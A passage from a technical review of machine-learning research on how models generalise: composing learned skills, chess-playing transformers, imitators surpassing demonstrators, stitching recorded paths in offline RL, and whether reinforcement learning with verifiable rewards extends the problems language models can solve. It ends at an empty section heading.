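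They also prove that a network can represent every combination with a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules. Memorising each task separately would take exponentially more neurons. This may be why larger models didn't simply memorise the tasks, though the proof doesn't show that training will find the compact solution.

Scale helped only if the training tasks covered the modules properly. Models failed when a module was missing from training, or when one group of modules never appeared with the rest. The second case is another instance of the unpulled lever problem, which a larger network can't solve. Accuracy also fell when modules appeared only rarely.

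Chang and colleagues had found that larger transformers needed just as many examples as smaller ones. The two results are compatible, because Redhardt and colleagues saw the benefit of size only where the data were sufficient. The tasks also differ. Adding up tables of weights follows a general rule that a network can learn, whereas a random lookup table has no rule. The training data also mattered in experiments on vision models. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount of data separately from its variety, and found that the variety rather than the amount led to generalisation.

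### Two facts in one pass

In these tasks, the input specifies which parts to combine, but when a question requires two facts from memory, the model has to work out which second fact it needs. Current work on this problem starts from a 2024 experiment by Wang and colleagues. After long training, their transformers could answer new two-step questions, but only if the middle entity had already been the middle entity of a question in training.

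Zhang and Chen use a similar test with two separate groups of 500 entities. Their models learned 10,000 single facts about both groups, but saw two-step sentences only about the first. An eight-layer transformer, a four-layer transformer that ran its layers twice, and DiscoLoop (an earlier design for this kind of task) each correctly answered at most 1.2% of the withheld two-step questions about the second group.

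Zhang and Chen's own design, Baton, also runs four layers twice, but converts the first run's result back into a token's input vector before the second run. When trained only to predict answers, its two best versions answered almost every withheld question. Zhang and Chen think a model has to meet three conditions to do this:

1. Both steps use the same computation that answers questions about single facts. The eight-layer transformer doesn't meet this condition.
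2. The middle entity enters the second step in the same form as a name in the text. When Zhang and Chen passed it on as a hidden vector instead, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 2%, although the first step still found the right entity at least 99.9% of the time.
3. The position that gives the final answer can't read an answer from the first run. If it can, the model may learn to copy that answer, and training no longer improves the second step.

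Zhang and Chen developed these conditions partly by studying the failures the conditions are supposed to explain, so the good fit is not surprising. The hidden-vector test is stronger evidence because they predicted its result in advance.

With next-token training, the best version reached an average peak of 78% on the withheld questions but ended at 49%. By then it still got all the single facts about the second group right and usually found the middle entity, but it failed at the second step. Performance on questions about the first group did not drop in this way, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the decline.

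One possible cause is memorisation. A training set contains only some of the possible sentences, and a model can lower its loss by learning which ones. When Zhang and Chen removed the randomness from the targets, accuracy peaked higher, at 93%, but still fell to 73%. Also removing the reward for memorising did not help further. With those targets, the decline stopped only when they stopped training the model to predict the other words in two-step sentences. They don't know why predicting those words damages the second step.

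Other training data might have given a different result. The training set had only two two-step sentences for each single fact about the first group. Zhang and Chen cite experiments with about 7 to 13 per fact, in which transformers that reuse their weights answered withheld questions without a special design. An ordinary eight-layer transformer still failed in one of those experiments.

### Facts that follow from a rule

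A rule can imply facts that a model has never seen. If left undoes right, and a step left from square 2 leads to square 1, then a step right from square 1 leads to square 2. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) tested whether models learn such rules from records of movement.

Detkov and Thomson used artificial worlds with 1,024 states. In one kind of world, "left" moved between states in a random pattern and "right" reversed every "left" move, so the model had to discover that the two actions were opposites. They withheld 5% of the moves from training, choosing only moves that could be deduced from the rule and the other 95%.

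Two models trained on the same two-step paths and correct answers but received different inputs. One received every state along the path, so it had the result of the first move when predicting the second. The other received only the starting state and the actions, and had to predict the state after each action.

Models that saw the intermediate states learned every training move but did no better than chance on the withheld ones. Making the model 17 times larger or training it for 20 times as long didn't help. Models that didn't see the intermediate states got at least 93% of the withheld moves right. Hiding the states also worked for two other rules, that the order of two actions doesn't matter and that two actions in a row have the same effect as a single third action. Average accuracy over the three rules was 96%.

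Hiding a model's current state probably helps because it removes an easy solution, which is to memorise each move separately. The model instead has to use its own result from the first move to calculate the second, which favours an internal description of the world in which moves can be combined.

This result is consistent with the evidence that models compose better when they write out intermediate steps. Written steps help a model chain together moves it already knows, whereas here the model had to infer a single move it had never seen. An agent could therefore follow long chains of familiar steps well but still be bad at filling gaps in its knowledge of an environment.

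The method failed for periodic rules, such as one where taking the same action three times brings you back to the start. Models stayed at chance for cycles of three, four and five steps, even when training paths had up to eight steps and so could include a full cycle. This rules out short paths as the explanation, but Detkov and Thomson don't offer another.

Accuracy also fell quickly when one inference depended on another. In a world where the order of actions didn't matter, models trained on two-step paths got 95% of withheld moves right when these followed directly from training moves. They got 49% right when they first had to infer another withheld move (two rounds of inference), 15% with three rounds, and 5% with four. Training on four-step paths raised accuracy for two rounds to 95%, but accuracy on the deepest inferences levelled off at roughly 20%.

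### When the training text gives the plan away

Showing a model the earlier part of the correct answer can also stop it from learning to plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan demonstrated this with the path-star task, in which several paths leave one starting point and the model must find the one that ends at a given goal.

Suppose two paths start at 5: 5→8→2→9 and 5→3→7→1. The prompt lists the links in random order, such as 7→1, 5→8 and 3→7, and then gives 5 as the start and 1 as the goal. The right answer is 5, 3, 7, 1. Only the first step requires a choice, because every point after 5 has at most one link leading onwards. To choose between 8 and 3, the model can follow each path to its end or work back from the goal, from 1 to 7 to 3.

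Training uses teacher forcing, so the model can see the correct 3 when it predicts 7 and only has to find the link that starts with 3. It can predict every later token the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its owner's body language.

A model that uses the cheat and guesses the first step has a log-loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ on that step and almost none on the rest of the path. The later tokens then no longer help train it to plan. It would have to learn the whole search from the first step alone, where finding just one link of the chain does not lower the loss.

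When the model generates its own path, it picks a first step at random and then follows that path correctly to its end. With $d$ paths, it reaches the right end one time in $d$. Bachmann and Nagarajan found this failure in both transformers and Mamba models, on test graphs from the same generator as the training graphs. The models failed because of an error at the first step, not because small errors added up over a long path.

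An agent trained to imitate expert play in the eight-door level could fail in the same way. Once the expert opens the right door, the rest of the route is easy to predict, so most of the recorded moves are examples of following a corridor and very few are examples of choosing a door.

Two changes to training support this explanation. If the model writes the path backwards, from goal to start, each step has only one possible link, and models learn the task easily. Teacherless training replaces the correct answer in the input with meaningless symbols, so the model has to predict the whole path from the prompt. This removes the cheat, and models learned the task in some of the cases Bachmann and Nagarajan tried. They call the evidence preliminary, since predicting a whole path at once can be too hard to learn.

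Researchers have since compared next-token and multi-token training on open-ended tasks, which have many right answers and where the aim is to produce new ones. In one task, the model names two siblings and then their parent from a family network it has memorised. It would be natural to choose the parent first, but the parent comes last in the text, where the model can infer it from the siblings. Models trained to predict several tokens together, through teacherless training or as diffusion models (which refine a whole text in stages), gave more varied and original answers than next-token models. Adding randomness through noise in the input also worked about as well as the usual method of sampling each output token. These tasks only loosely imitate creative work, and a new answer to the sibling task still combines memorised facts.

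### From small models to large ones

Large pretrained models differ from these small ones in training data as well as size. Moisio and colleagues discuss an experiment in which pretrained language models easily passed the COGS phrase test. Those models had been trained on many sentences like "The pizza in the oven burned", so their success doesn't show that they could have learned the structure from COGS alone. A transformer that fails after training on only three kinds of noun phrase might still succeed after training on ordinary English. Moisio and colleagues think the gap between words and structures is probably insignificant for models trained on ordinary English, although they haven't tested this.

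The results on scale are also hard to apply to large models. Redhardt and colleagues could check whether every module appeared and whether the groups mixed, because they had defined the modules themselves. Nobody has a list of the modules in ordinary text or in a software agent's work, so we can't tell in advance which abilities appear in enough combinations in a large model's training data.

Many of the failures also occur when a model has to answer in a single pass. An agent that can write notes, look up facts or test an action can work around them. None of these small models was trained with reinforcement learning.

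Detkov and Thomson fine-tuned pretrained language models of 270 million to 4 billion parameters on artificial data, a compromise between control and realism. The data described family relations between renamed people. Some models were trained on sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", and others on sentences such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", which leaves out the middle person. Models trained on the first wording got about 1% of withheld facts right, while those trained on the second got 73% of grandparent facts right and 45% of facts that required reversing a one-to-one relation. The benefit of hiding the middle step therefore carried over to pretrained models.

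The 73% is partly due to a shortcut, because "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" restates the withheld fact that Vera is Dana's grandparent. When Detkov and Thomson removed such paths from the training data of a small model, accuracy fell from 92% to 50%. Neither wording taught the language models to infer children from parents, a task in which one parent can have several children. In a small artificial family tree, even a 10% chance of a second child reduced accuracy from 99% to 63%.

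Pruthi and colleagues ran a similar check with a pretrained model, Llama3-8B, which they fine-tuned to predict the output of short programs. Accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data included other programs that computed the same function, and very little when it didn't. This held even after they replaced the functions' names with random strings. But they couldn't control how the programs differed in length or structure, and they don't claim that equivalent programs were the only reason for the gain.

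## Experiments: game-playing policies trained by prediction

Most of the composition tasks had only right or wrong answers, but a move in a game can be legal and still be bad. Games therefore let experimenters test separately whether a model has learned the rules and whether it can choose good moves in unfamiliar positions. Because players have ratings, experimenters can also test whether a model can play better than the players it learned to imitate.

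### Legal moves and good moves

Mészáros and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to copy the moves of Stockfish, a leading chess program that searches through possible continuations before it moves. Stockfish spent 0.05 seconds scoring each legal move in positions from ten million online games, and the model learned to predict the move with the highest score. The model's only input was the current position, and it did no search. It could choose illegal moves.

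The tests used about 1,000 positions of each kind. Some kinds had been removed from the training data, such as boards with three white queens. Others came from Chess960, a version of chess in which the back-row pieces start in shuffled order. The most extreme were artificial boards with two kings, two to four white rooks and 3 to 15 white knights.

| Positions | Legal moves | Engine's best move | In engine's top ten |
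|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Other familiar positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles on boards of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Extra pieces, such as a third queen | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Two bishops on squares of one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Rooks and up to 15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

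The model made only four illegal moves in the 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles, each time moving a piece that was shielding its own king from attack. It avoided this mistake in the other 338 puzzles with such a piece. A third queen moves like the first two, so these boards are new combinations of known parts, and the model handled them well.

Puzzles are the clearest test of how well the model chooses moves, because usually only one move at each turn is good. The model found the whole solution, three or four moves on average, in 58.8% of familiar puzzles and 54.7% of unfamiliar ones. The drop is small, though the unfamiliar puzzles had slightly shorter solutions, which may have helped.

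Outside puzzles, several moves are often about equally good, so a player can choose a different move from Stockfish without making a mistake. On 100 ordinary positions, a newer version of Stockfish with more time to search chose the same move as the Stockfish training labels only 63% of the time, compared with 99% on puzzles. The model's 56.3% match rate on ordinary positions therefore understates how often it chooses a good move.

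Counting any move in the engine's top ten has the opposite problem at the start of a game. Only pawns and knights can move, which allows at most 20 legal moves, so a random one would be in the top ten at least half the time. The model's choices in Chess960 also seem carried over from ordinary chess. It opened by moving one of the same two pawns two squares in 72% of the starting positions, while Stockfish chose those moves in 28%.

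The results on boards with extra pieces are harder to interpret. A player with three queens often has many winning moves, so some of the moves that differed from Stockfish's may have been just as good, but the rankings don't show how much worse one move was than another. On the boards full of knights, the model's choices were probably close to random. Such a board can easily have 60 legal moves, and picking one at random would give the best move about 2% of the time and one of the top ten about 17% of the time.

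### Whole games of unfamiliar chess

Complete games can be scored without judging single moves. Mészáros and colleagues had the model play 500 games of each of three versions of chess against five weakened settings of Stockfish. Counting a draw as half a win, it scored 61% in ordinary chess and 36% in Chess960. Weak opening play can't fully explain the drop, because full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games.

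The third version was Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The model scored 15% against a program adapted for the game and finished last. It won 45 of its 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. Black's goal was new to the model, but capturing pieces is useful in ordinary chess too, so the wins don't show that the model inferred the goal from the board.

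The model's results in ordinary chess and Chess960 were closer against opponents on the chess site Lichess than against Stockfish. Its rating was 1550 in ordinary chess, better than about 49% of players, and 1571 in Chess960, better than about 43%. In Horde it was better than only 8%. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people, like the model, rely on remembered patterns and so play worse in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches in the same way in both. The comparison is rough because the opponents differed. People were the opponents in 14% of the ordinary games and 57% of the Chess960 games, and other programs were the opponents in the rest. The average opponent was rated 1572 in ordinary chess and 2041 in Chess960.

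### Playing better than the demonstrators

That model learned from an engine far stronger than itself. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied whether an imitator can beat its demonstrators. They trained models on games between weak players and worked out when such a model should do better than any of those players.

Suppose that in a position with five possible moves, each player chooses the best move 60% of the time and each of the other four 10% of the time. A perfect predictor that picks moves with the probabilities it predicts will also choose the best move 60% of the time. More generally, if $k$ players $f_1, \dots, f_k$ contribute equally to the records of every position, the predictor $\bar f$ earns their average reward,

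$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i),$$

so it can't beat the best of them. But a model that always takes the likeliest move will choose the best one every time. In effect it takes a majority vote, which removes errors that differ from player to player.

Language models usually have a temperature setting that moves between these two ways of choosing. At temperature $\tau$, the probability of an action becomes proportional to $p(a)^{1/\tau}$. In the example, the best move's probability rises from 60% at $\tau = 1$ to 90% at $\tau = 0.5$ and 99.7% at $\tau = 0.25$.

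The same method can combine specialists. Two players might each know the best move in a different half of all positions and pick at random among five moves in the other half. Each plays the best move 60% of the time overall. In any position, one of them always plays the best move and the other plays it one time in five, so it again makes up 60% of the records. A model that always takes the most likely move therefore plays the best move in every position.

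Lowering the temperature works like a majority vote among the players, so it helps only where their most common move is a good one. If 60% of them make the same mistake in a position, a model that always plays the most likely move will make it every time, and so do worse than a model that samples.

To test this on real games, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on Lichess games, excluding players above a chosen rating. The models received only written lists of moves, not the board. With the temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached a rating of about 1500. On the usual scale, a player rated 1500 should score about 95% against one rated 1000. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them.

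Zhang and colleagues think this third model failed because better players' choices are less varied, so a vote has fewer differing errors to remove. In positions that occurred often enough to measure, moves did become less varied as the rating limit rose. But about 1500 may also be the highest rating a model of this size can reach when playing from lists of moves.

Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. This fits the idea that lowering the temperature helped mainly by avoiding occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues say their results offer no evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert couldn't.

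### Combining what different people know

Voting works only when several people have faced the same problem. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe two other ways an imitator can outperform every source it learned from. They tested voting and these two methods on made-up facts so that they could control what each simulated expert knew.

They call the majority vote "skill denoising". When each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and gave scattered wrong answers about the rest, a model trained on 100 experts answered over 80% of questions correctly.

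In "skill selection", experts know different subjects and write mostly about what they know. The model can then learn each subject mainly from the people who understand it, even if everyone else shares the same misconception. For two experts $a$ and $b$, a model that samples from its predictions can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g_a(x) - g_b(x))\big] > 0,$$

where $r_a(x)$ is how well $a$ answers question $x$ on average and $g_a(x)$ is the share of the training examples on $x$ that come from $a$. In other words, the expert who is better on a question must also tend to write more about it. With enough such experts, a model learned nearly all the facts even though each expert knew only 1% of them.

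"Skill generalisation" covers questions that no expert can answer alone. For example, one expert may know who someone's mother is, while another knows where the mother was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter language model on the experts' single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts for which one expert knew both steps. The model answered 34% of the two-step questions that needed two experts, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Letting it write out the middle step raised this to over 60%. Once the model has written "her mother is Helen", a single expert could answer the remaining question, so the task becomes skill selection.

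Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery". In the eight-door level, for example, a model could learn to trace the route back from the goal if a few of the recorded players did so, but neither voting nor choosing the right expert would produce the method if none did.

### Joining recorded paths

An agent can also combine different people's experience by following one recorded path until it meets another that leads to the goal. Researchers call this stitching, and they usually study it in offline RL, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. *Reinformer* (2024) gives the example of a maze with two recorded paths. One goes from the start to a crossing and then the wrong way. The other starts elsewhere, passes through the same crossing and reaches the goal. An agent that switches paths at the crossing can get from the start to the goal,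 which no recorded player did.

Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, explain why a predictor may fail at this. An imitator learns to reach goals from examples that each contain a situation, the recorded action and, as the goal, a place the same player reached later. At test time, the imitator predicts the action for a given goal. In the maze, the start and the goal never appear in the same recording, so the imitator never trains on that pair. Collecting more recordings from the same players doesn't change this.

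Many value-based RL methods avoid the problem by estimating the value of each place from the value of the next. On the second path, the crossing leads to the goal, so the crossing gets a high value. On the first path, the start leads to the crossing, so the start gets a high value too, even though neither path goes from the start to the goal.

Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the start–goal pairs in maze tests meant to require stitching already appeared in the training data. Earlier work had reported that imitators did well on these tests. The team made new recordings in which each player stayed in one region of the maze, then tested imitators on goals in other regions. Both RvS (a simple network) and Decision Transformer (which predicts actions from the recent history and the desired outcome) struggled. For Decision Transformer, neither ten times more data nor more layers made much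 difference.

Changing the training examples did help. When an example's goal lay close to a place on another recorded path, Ghugare and colleagues sometimes replaced the goal with a later place on that path. This gave the imitator start–goal pairs that no player had completed, and it improved RvS on five of six maze tasks. The method must identify which places are close together, which is easy on a map but harder when the agent sees only images.

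Plain imitation still lags on newer tests. *MSPR* (2026) reports that, with recordings too short to reach the test goals, goal-directed cloning succeeded 45% of the time in a medium-sized maze with a simulated four-legged robot. HIQL, an offline RL method that sets intermediate goals, succeeded 93% of the time. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (October 2026) found that cloning did moderately well in smaller mazes but struggled in larger ones. Training on generated goals beyond the recorded ones improved its performance. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls stitching the central limitation of Decision Transformer.

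Methods that don't pass values from place to place may also be able to stitch. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) compared value-passing methods with Monte Carlo methods, which learn values only from what happened later in the same attempt. The agents moved boxes around a grid. When they had practised with some boxes already in place and then had to move all of them, the Monte Carlo methods often did about as well as the others. Larger networks helped both kinds of method, and network size mattered more than the choice of method.

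A different test in the same grid was much harder. The agents practised moving boxes from one quarter of the board to a neighbouring quarter, then had to move them to the diagonally opposite one. Performance fell quickly as the number of boxes grew, even for methods that pass values along. Bortkiewicz and colleagues point out that joining two familiar tasks can create boards the agent never saw in training, because it may carry one box onwards while others are still in the middle quarter. These agents learned by trial and error, so their successes don't contradict the failure of imitators trained on fixed recordings.

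Stitching also requires the goal to appear somewhere in the recordings. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026) treats goals outside the training data as a separate problem.

### Learning to experiment from recordings

If nobody pulls a lever in any recording, combining the recordings cannot show what the lever does. But recordings can show people trying out unfamiliar things, and an agent might learn to do the same. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, using a small system of five variables, A to E, some of which influenced others. The influences changed in every episode. The agent had five steps to set variables and watch the effects, and then had to make one named variable as large as possible.

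A transformer learned by behaviour cloning to copy a recorded expert that set each variable once, worked out from the results which variables influenced which, and chose the best action. D had no direct or indirect influence on E in any training episode. In the tests, the strongest influences on E ran through D, and in the hardest version, the best way to raise E was to set D.

With its weights fixed, the agent earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than those of simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value or picking the variable most correlated with the target. In another test, with ten variables, the agent received a list of the five that mattered in that episode. It learned to experiment on just those five, even when it had never seen the expert test that set.

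The agent needed to run its own experiments during the test. Lampinen and colleagues also trained and tested agents that could only watch the variables change on their own. These did much worse, and agents with no observation phase did worse still. Generalisation also depended on variety in training. The main experiment allowed 1,277 different patterns of influence. Agents generalised less well with 428 and poorly with 195.

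The expert began each episode without knowing the influences and learned about them through experiments that appear in the recording. Delusion happens when the agent lacks information that the expert had, so its cause is absent here. In the padlock experiment, by contrast, the experts already knew the code, so their games contained no examples of searching for it.

Training on explanations can also resolve ambiguities in the recorded actions. Lampinen and colleagues trained agents on recordings in which the rewarded object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so the actions and rewards couldn't show which feature mattered. The agents also learned to predict a sentence explaining each reward. When they later faced objects that each differed from the others in only one feature, they chose by whichever feature, shape or texture, their training explanations had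 described.

Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text, was then tested on a similar task. It had to change one feature of an object at a time to find out which feature brought a reward. Its prompt contained four example games in which the rewarded feature was always one of two, and in the test it was the third. Chinchilla did well only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

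In both tests, the models learned to apply a demonstrated method of experimenting to a result they had never seen, but they didn't have to invent the method. The recorded expert had set D in every training episode, although this never affected E, and the example games in Chinchilla's prompt tested all three features in the same fixed order.

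## Experiments: whether reinforcement learning extends the set of problems a model can solve

Reinforcement learning (RL) can reward a method that no demonstrator used, but only if the model tries it. Whether RL can teach a language model to solve new problems therefore depends heavily on how often the model already finds a solution by chance.

### Why the model has to find a solution first

In the experiments below, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. GRPO, a widely used method, compares the answers within a group. An answer with reward $r_i$ gets the weight

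$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation (plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). If one answer in a group of eight is correct, it gets a weight of about 2.6 and each wrong answer gets about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the reward teaches the model nothing about that problem.

Many RL methods also penalise the model for moving away from the base model. Suppose the penalty is $\beta$ times the divergence $D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$. Setting the derivative of reward minus penalty to zero gives $\log \pi = \log \pi_{\text{base}} + r/\beta$ plus a constant, so the best policy is

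$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the odds of success rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. For $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 22,000, which would raise a success rate of 1 in 100,000 to 18%. Only an answer with zero probability would remain impossible, and a language model formally gives every answer a positive probability.

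The formula also gives no reason for RL to make a model worse at anything. Every correct answer gains by the same factor, so rare correct answers keep their share among the correct ones, and pass@k can't fall for any $k$. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, concludes that any fall must come from training on a limited number of samples. (RLVR stands for RL with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards from an automatic check.)

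Practical support depends on those samples. Suppose a solution needs five unusual choices, and the model makes each with probability 0.1, independently of the others. It makes all five once in 100,000 attempts on average, so about one in 12,500 groups of eight attempts contains a success. If the model first trains on easier problems that each need just one of the choices, about 57% of groups contain a success, so RL can make that choice more common. If this training raises the probability of each choice to 0.5, the model makes all five once in 32 attempts on average, and about 22% of groups contain a success.

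RL could then teach the model a solution that nobody demonstrated and that the base model would almost never have produced. But this works only if what the model learns on the easier problems carries over to the hard one, and if practising one choice doesn't make the others rarer.

### What pretraining has to supply

The model's first successes have to come from somewhere, usually from pretraining, the initial next-token training on a large body of text. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, studied when that training provides them. They compare the distribution $\pi$ of the training data with the trained model $\hat\pi$ through

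$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = P_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

This is the share of responses in the data whose probability under the model is at most $1/N$ of their probability in the data, so a low value means good coverage. They prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N, which draws $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. For RL, they claim only that some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary".

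A model can have good coverage despite a very high log-loss. Suppose one recorded response in 1,000 uses a rare method, and a model trains on 500 recordings, none of which use it. If the model matches those recordings exactly, it gives the rare method a probability of zero. Its expected log-loss is then infinite, although it has missed only 0.1% of the data's responses. The excess log-loss on whole responses can also grow with their length, but Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that coverage need not get worse as responses get longer. In their experiment on a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes worsened during training while the model's overall distance from the data kept shrinking. Coverage was also the better predictor of pass@k for large $k$.

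The theory assumes that the model can represent the data's distribution and that the data contain good responses with reasonable probability. It helps explain why a pretrained model can occasionally produce a solution that few people wrote down, but it is much less useful for explaining solutions that nobody wrote down, which the model would have to assemble from parts.

### The base model catches up

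If RL only makes existing solutions more frequent, a base model with enough attempts should solve everything that the RL model solves. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family. It compared each model before and after RL on the same mathematics, programming and visual problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

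The RL models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In Yue and colleagues' own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. Making the RL model's output as random as the base model's recovered only a little of the loss.

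Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success, although they could produce many correct answers on AIME, an American mathematics competition. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses per problem would solve about 23% of the problems and 1,024 would solve about 64%. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On school mathematics, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, though that sample is tiny. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for the programming results, because a guess is very unlikely to pass a set of software tests.

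Yue and colleagues go further and claim that all the RL model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model, but their direct evidence for this is weaker. For two AIME problems, they used perplexity, which is based on the average log-loss per token, to measure how well the base model predicted the RL model's answers. These answers were at least as predictable to the base model as its own. But a few unlikely, decisive steps may barely change the average over a long answer. If five tokens in a 1,000-token answer have probability 0.1 instead of 0.5, perplexity rises by less than 1%, while the probability of the whole answer falls by a factor of 3,125.

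A model trained on the written solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, beat its base model at every number of attempts. This fits the sampling argument, because a model that learns from another model's solutions doesn't have to find them first.

Given many attempts, the base model often catches up with the RL model, but not always. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that RL raised success even at many attempts on Zebra puzzles, logic problems in which clues determine who owns what. It suggests that RL has more to add on these puzzles because they are rarer than mathematics in pretraining data. On AIME, the base model overtook the RL model at 7 billion parameters but not at 32 billion. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues reported that longer, carefully controlled RL can extend what a model is able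 to solve.

### Problems gained and problems lost

A model's pass@k can fall even when it learns to solve new problems, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* by looking at individual problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems, going through the set 20 times with eight attempts at each problem. Before and after training, they gave the model 256 attempts at each problem in three test sets. The table shows how many problems the model solved only before or only after training, and how many correct answers it gave to those problems.

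| | At least 1 correct | At least 2 | At least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained, of 265 unsolved before | 38 | 17 | 3 |
| Lost, of 711 solved before | 152 | 91 | 32 |

Chance can produce many such changes. If a problem's success rate stays the same and the model solves it only once across the two evaluations, that success is equally likely to fall in either. If the model solves it five times, the chance that all five successes fall in the later evaluation is about 3%. Only three gains rest on at least five successes, and among hundreds of problems, a few such gains might occur by chance.

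If chance in sampling were the only difference, gains and losses should have been about equal, but there were four times as many losses. The results therefore show that training made the model lose solutions, while the evidence that it gained any is much weaker. After only two passes through the training set, more problems counted as gained (70), but only three of those had five or more correct answers.

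Chen, Zheng and colleagues attribute the losses to training that continues after it stops being useful. If a model gets one of eight attempts right, its estimated success rate is 12.5%, and at that rate it would almost certainly succeed within 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can concentrate the model's answers on a few methods. Between the fifth and twentieth training passes, average pass@1 on two of the test sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

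To test this explanation, they trained only on problems for which all eight attempts had failed. GRPO learns nothing from such groups, but they used a different rule that penalises every wrong answer. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on two harder test sets. Lowering the probability of some wrong answers raises the probability of other answers, possibly including a correct one the model has never sampled. The reward doesn't indicate which answer is correct, so which answers gain probability depends on the probabilities the model already assigns.

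Their full method, which gives most weight to problems with few or no successes, matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four test sets, but on three of them the gain was 0.4 points or less. On AIME 2025 it was 10 points, or three problems out of 30, and each method had only one training run. In *AGPO*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) also rely mainly on penalising wrong answers and report better pass@k on mathematics problems.

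### Where the losses occur

Zhou finds the losses in problems that the base model solves in less than 10% of attempts, but often enough (about 0.2% or more) to have at least a 40% chance of one success in 256 attempts. At a success rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer. GRPO gets no learning signal from those groups, but its updates on other problems still change the shared weights, so the model can lose a rare solution before training has reinforced it.

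Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO three times on olympiad problems. Average pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 barely changed, from 69.1% to 68.3%. But on the rarely solved problems in a separate set of 3,000, pass@256 fell by 39 points, with an average of 654 problems lost.

These figures are hard to reconcile. Zhou also reports only 201 lost problems across all difficulty levels, which can't be right if that count and the 654 cover the same set. Losing 654 problems out of 3,000 would also lower pass@256 by about 22 points unless the model gained nearly as many elsewhere. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The losses plausibly occur where Zhou reports them, which fits the sampling argument, but their number is uncertain.

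Zhou's remedy first samples eight answers to each problem from the base model. If none is correct, it replaces the reward training on that problem with a penalty for moving away from the base model. This raised pass@256 to 73.0% and pass@1 to 29.0%. In a single further run of ordinary GRPO, stopping after 300 updates instead of 1,000 gave the same pass@1 as the full run and a higher pass@256 (70.2% compared with 68.4%).

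Zhou protects the problems on which every attempt failed, whereas Chen, Zheng and colleagues train on those problems. Both approaches helped, so neither result establishes why ordinary training loses solutions. The studies agree more closely that changing which problems receive updates, or stopping training earlier, can avoid much of the loss. Neither shows that RL enables a model to regularly solve problems far beyond the base model's reach. In Zhou's experiments, models trained either way still found almost no correct answers to the hardest group of problems.

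### Adding solutions from a teacher

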